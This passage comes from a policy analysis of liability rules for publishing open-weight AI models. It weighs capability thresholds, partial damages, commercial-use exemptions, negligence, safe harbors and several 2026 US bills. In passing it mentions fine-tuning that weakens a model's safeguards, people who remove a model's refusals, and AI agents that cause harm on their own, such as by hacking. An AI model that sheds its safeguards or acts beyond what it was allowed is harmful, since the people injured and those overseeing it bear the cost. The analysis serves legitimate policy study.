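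Probably no one can estimate the harm that accurately. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Anthropic flagged a closed model, Opus 4, as possibly posing a high risk of helping people make biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. This comparison is limited because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons and Anthropic did not disclose its thresholds. Still, it shows that developers were applying different standards. A legal definition would need a standard that outsiders could check.

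### A fixed line when open models keep improving

Under a threshold, a developer just below the line owes nothing, while one just above it pays for all the harm its model causes. If the general model fell just above the line, its developer would keep the weights private.

As models improve, more of them cross a fixed line. If a legislature had drawn the line at solving half of Moonshot's hacking tasks, the rule would not have covered Kimi K3 in July 2026 but would have covered its successor in October. Within a year or two, every open model that businesses wanted to use might be above the line, including many that added almost no danger beyond that of models people could already download. A rule that at first restricted only exceptional models would then restrict open weights in general.

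Defenders of liability could let the threshold for a dangerous release rise as the best available models improve, but developers could then take turns raising the danger in small steps. SB 1047 instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find in public sources, such as textbooks. Other large models did not count as public sources, so a developer could not have defended a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.

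Wrongly blocking a dangerous model that has close substitutes does society far less harm than releasing one that has none. That is a reason not to move the line merely because a rival has crossed it. The line should move when defenses improve, for example when companies have fixed the flaws that such a model can find or when a country can produce a vaccine quickly.

Lawmakers could also avoid drawing a line by charging every developer only part of the damages. If the share were 30 percent, the general model's developer would expect to pay $30 million and would publish, while the hazardous model's developer would expect to pay $600 million and would not. Any share between 10 and 50 percent would lead both developers to the right decision, and nobody would have to classify the models. This works only if developers have the money to pay, so partial liability can replace the line for ordinary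 harms but not for catastrophes.

### Commercial motive

Liability could also be limited to developers who publish for profit, exempting volunteers and charities. American products liability already comes close to this, since it covers only commercial sale or distribution, which can include giving away samples to attract customers. It does not cover a hobbyist who puts weights online, but it might cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services, if a court accepts that weights are a product.

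The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of that question. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defects without proof of carelessness. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds this free software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

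The exemption may not cover all open-weight models. Some developers publish weights under licenses that restrict their use, so their models may not count as free and open-source software. It is also unclear when a free release by a profit-making company is part of its commercial activity. The directive clearly treats software as commercial when it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security or compatibility, but a company can earn money from a free model in less direct ways.

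The exemption works well when a business puts a volunteer's model into a faulty product, because the injured person can sue the business. When a criminal uses the model, there is no business to sue, so the exemption works badly.

Bryan Choi, a law professor, has compared special protection for open-source AI with charitable immunity, a rule under which American courts once protected hospitals and other charities from negligence suits. Judges worried that damages would use up money donated for good works. Their reasoning resembles the argument about external benefits, since a charity also collects little of the value it creates. Most states abandoned or narrowed the immunity during the twentieth century, partly because charities could buy insurance and partly because the immunity made injured people bear the cost of charitable work.

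The insurance argument is weaker for AI while insurers are pulling back from covering it, but the point about generosity still holds. New Jersey kept a version of charitable immunity that bars negligence suits by the people a charity serves but not by outsiders. A similar rule for open weights would stop users from suing over bad advice from a free model, but would still let a stranger sue if a criminal used the model to hurt them.

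A developer's motive for releasing a model does not show how dangerous the model is. If profit-making companies account for the same share of hazardous releases as of general ones, a rule that stops only commercial releases gives up about $13 of net benefit for every dollar of net loss it prevents. A legislature might still exempt volunteers because they cannot pay or because suing them seems unfair, but it should not expect the exemption to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

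One American bill does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes liability for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered product, for personal or commercial use or for use by others. That definition could include a volunteer who publishes weights. It could also include an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals, although victims would first have to identify that person.

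### Reasonable care

A legislature could avoid drawing a line by requiring every developer to take reasonable care and leaving juries to decide what that means. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has pointed out that this is difficult for open weights, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can always have stronger safeguards than one that publishes it. Every open release would look careless if reasonable care meant using the best safeguards available.

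If juries accepted the argument that Ball fears, a moderate rule could become close to a ban. The developers of all 98 general releases would expect to lose in court and would keep the weights private. Society would lose $34.3 billion of net benefit to prevent a net loss of $2.6 billion.

Negligence law does not require this result, since publishing the general model is reasonable under Learned Hand's formula. But plaintiffs' lawyers can describe the missing safeguards in detail, while the lost benefits would have been spread over people who never appear in court. A legislature that adopted negligence should therefore state that publishing weights is not careless in itself and that the benefits of openness count. It could make an exception for models with specified dangerous abilities, but it would then again face the problem of defining those abilities.

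### Tiers and safe harbors

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, under which developers could publish a model as widely as its demonstrated safety allowed. It recommends that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and publish their testing methods, so that every developer faces the same standard. It suggests building on the British institute's "safety case", a structured argument that states a developer's claims about a system's safety and the evidence for them. According to the report, formal international standards would be better in principle, but the bodies that write them are too slow.

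The proposal addresses a failure of voluntary rules. When the report appeared, developers had no common standard for deciding which models to publish, and one company could release a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Meta, for example, had published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The report also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A tier based on testing the model as released could therefore be too lenient, so testers should retrain an open model before assigning its tier.

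Requiring evidence of safety before publication also puts the burden on the developer, which was Howard's complaint about SB 1047. The burden would be light for the small model if its tier required only a cheap test to show that it lacked specified abilities. If every tier required a full safety case, universities and volunteers would probably stop publishing.

A legislature could tie liability to the tiers through a safe harbor. A developer whose model passed the tests for open release would not face strict liability for later misuse. This would address the fear that a jury will judge an old release by new standards. It would also encourage developers to test for dangers, which ordinary liability may discourage.

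The tests may miss some hazardous models. If they catch 90 percent, one in ten hazardous models would be released with legal protection. The protection should therefore end if the developer hid relevant results or knew of a danger that the tests did not cover. Negligence claims should also remain available, perhaps with a passing result treated as strong evidence of care. Developers would have less certainty than they would like, but complete immunity would give them no reason to look for dangers that the official tests don't measure.

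The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, proposes a narrower safe harbor. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, it would protect eligible developers from liability for errors that arise when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve clients. It would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside the professional use of the product. For open releases, it would therefore remove some ordinary claims but not claims over criminal misuse, which would benefit low-risk releases and leave hazardous ones with most of their liability.

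### Who should draw the line

The Trump administration would leave the matter largely to the courts. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both think existing liability law would work better than new rules. The experts Eastland interviewed were less confident, because few precedents show how careful developers must be or how developers and users should share responsibility. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and "no one could be liable under current law".

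Courts know what happened in a case and can adapt a rule to facts that no legislature foresaw. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce the common law's role in governing AI and set up a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

However, courts would learn about open weights from an unrepresentative set of cases. If developers published all 100 releases in the example, the 98 general models would lead to about five large cyberattacks, while the chance of a catastrophe from either hazardous model would be 0.4 percent. Judges would therefore spend years hearing about injuries from models that society was right to want, and would probably never hear a case about the releases that most needed deterring. They might make the rule too strict for general models and never get the chance to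 develop one for hazardous models.

A legislature can act before anyone is injured. It can also decide openly how many useful releases it is willing to lose to stop a dangerous one, a political judgment that juries are poorly suited to make. But legislatures are slow, and any number they write into a statute will go out of date. SB 1047 allowed for this by letting a state agency revise the computing threshold starting in 2027, while the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

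A regulator can test a model before publication, when keeping it private still protects people. The British and American institutes had early access to Kimi K3, so such testing is practical, at least for hacking. Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone is inadequate and wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

Regulators have their own bias toward stopping too many releases, because the public will blame an official who approves a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice if an official blocks a useful model. If two in every 100 releases are hazardous, stopping seven general ones by mistake is enough to make the system harmful. A regulator should therefore have to estimate the benefits of a release and defend a refusal in court.

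The legislature should name the dangerous abilities and the penalties, an agency should maintain the tests, and courts should decide who caused an injury and what it cost. Courts could continue applying ordinary negligence to models well below the line. Anthropic has proposed a more centralized arrangement. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the threshold would be 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. A single agency would give developers one standard to meet, but its mistakes would affect every release in the country.

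### What the 2026 proposals would do to an open release

California was the first to put such rules into force, when S.B. 53, its law on the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they make it available, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Publishing weights counts as making a model available. The developer of the hazardous model could still publish it and comply, because the law penalizes broken promises and missing reports but not the release itself. The law also gives victims no new claim for damages.

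A second California law, A.B. 316, which took effect at the same time, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This matters for open weights because it covers both the original developer and anyone who altered the model. But a developer can still argue that it did not cause the injury or could not have foreseen it, and those are its best defenses when a criminal has misused the weights.

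On October 7, 2026, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill had not yet been formally introduced at that stage. It concerns harm caused by developers' agents, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

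The act's effect on open releases depends on whether an agent that a stranger builds from published weights counts as the developer's agent. If it does, developers face strict liability with no allowance for external benefits, and they keep their general models private. If it doesn't, a company would have to pay for harm caused by agents it runs itself but not by more dangerous copies it has given away, so some companies would have a reason to publish their weights. Congress could avoid both results by covering published weights only when the model has specified dangerous abilities.

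A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy uses a model's ability to hack as its test. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc says a developer would be liable if it failed to place reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Monitoring and refusals might be enough for a hosted model, but the developer of an open model would probably have to limit the skill during training, which Moonshot tried with only modest success. A court that demanded more than training can now achieve would in effect forbid the release.

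The duty of care that Senate leaders were negotiating in September would give the government a more direct role. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A follow-up article, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models. The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

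Blocking a release would do more good for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a company can withdraw a hosted model after a problem appears. It would also stop a developer too poor for damages to deter. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft Senate bill would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities. She lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that have them, and these companies mostly sell closed models. If the line were drawn at the frontier, an open model several months behind might not be covered even if it could help someone start an epidemic. If the duty covered open models, an undefined standard of "reasonable" precautions would raise Ball's problem.

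The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Rozen thought the measure was unlikely to become law because President Trump had said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign it. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day as the CLAIM draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

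Other drafts combine new duties with limits on state law. A Senate draft from earlier in the year would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty while overriding state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. For open releases, the strict liability claims would be the main worry if they applied regardless of a model's danger. A milder House draft would make frontier developers disclose information about their models and obtain outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These requirements would add costs to an open release without making the developer pay for misuse.

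The House draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate's duty-of-care proposal includes a similar override for certain risks. Either bill might displace a state statute based on the Future of Life Institute's model bill. If the House draft did so, a developer with a hazardous model might have to pay for an audit and publish the results, but could still release the weights.
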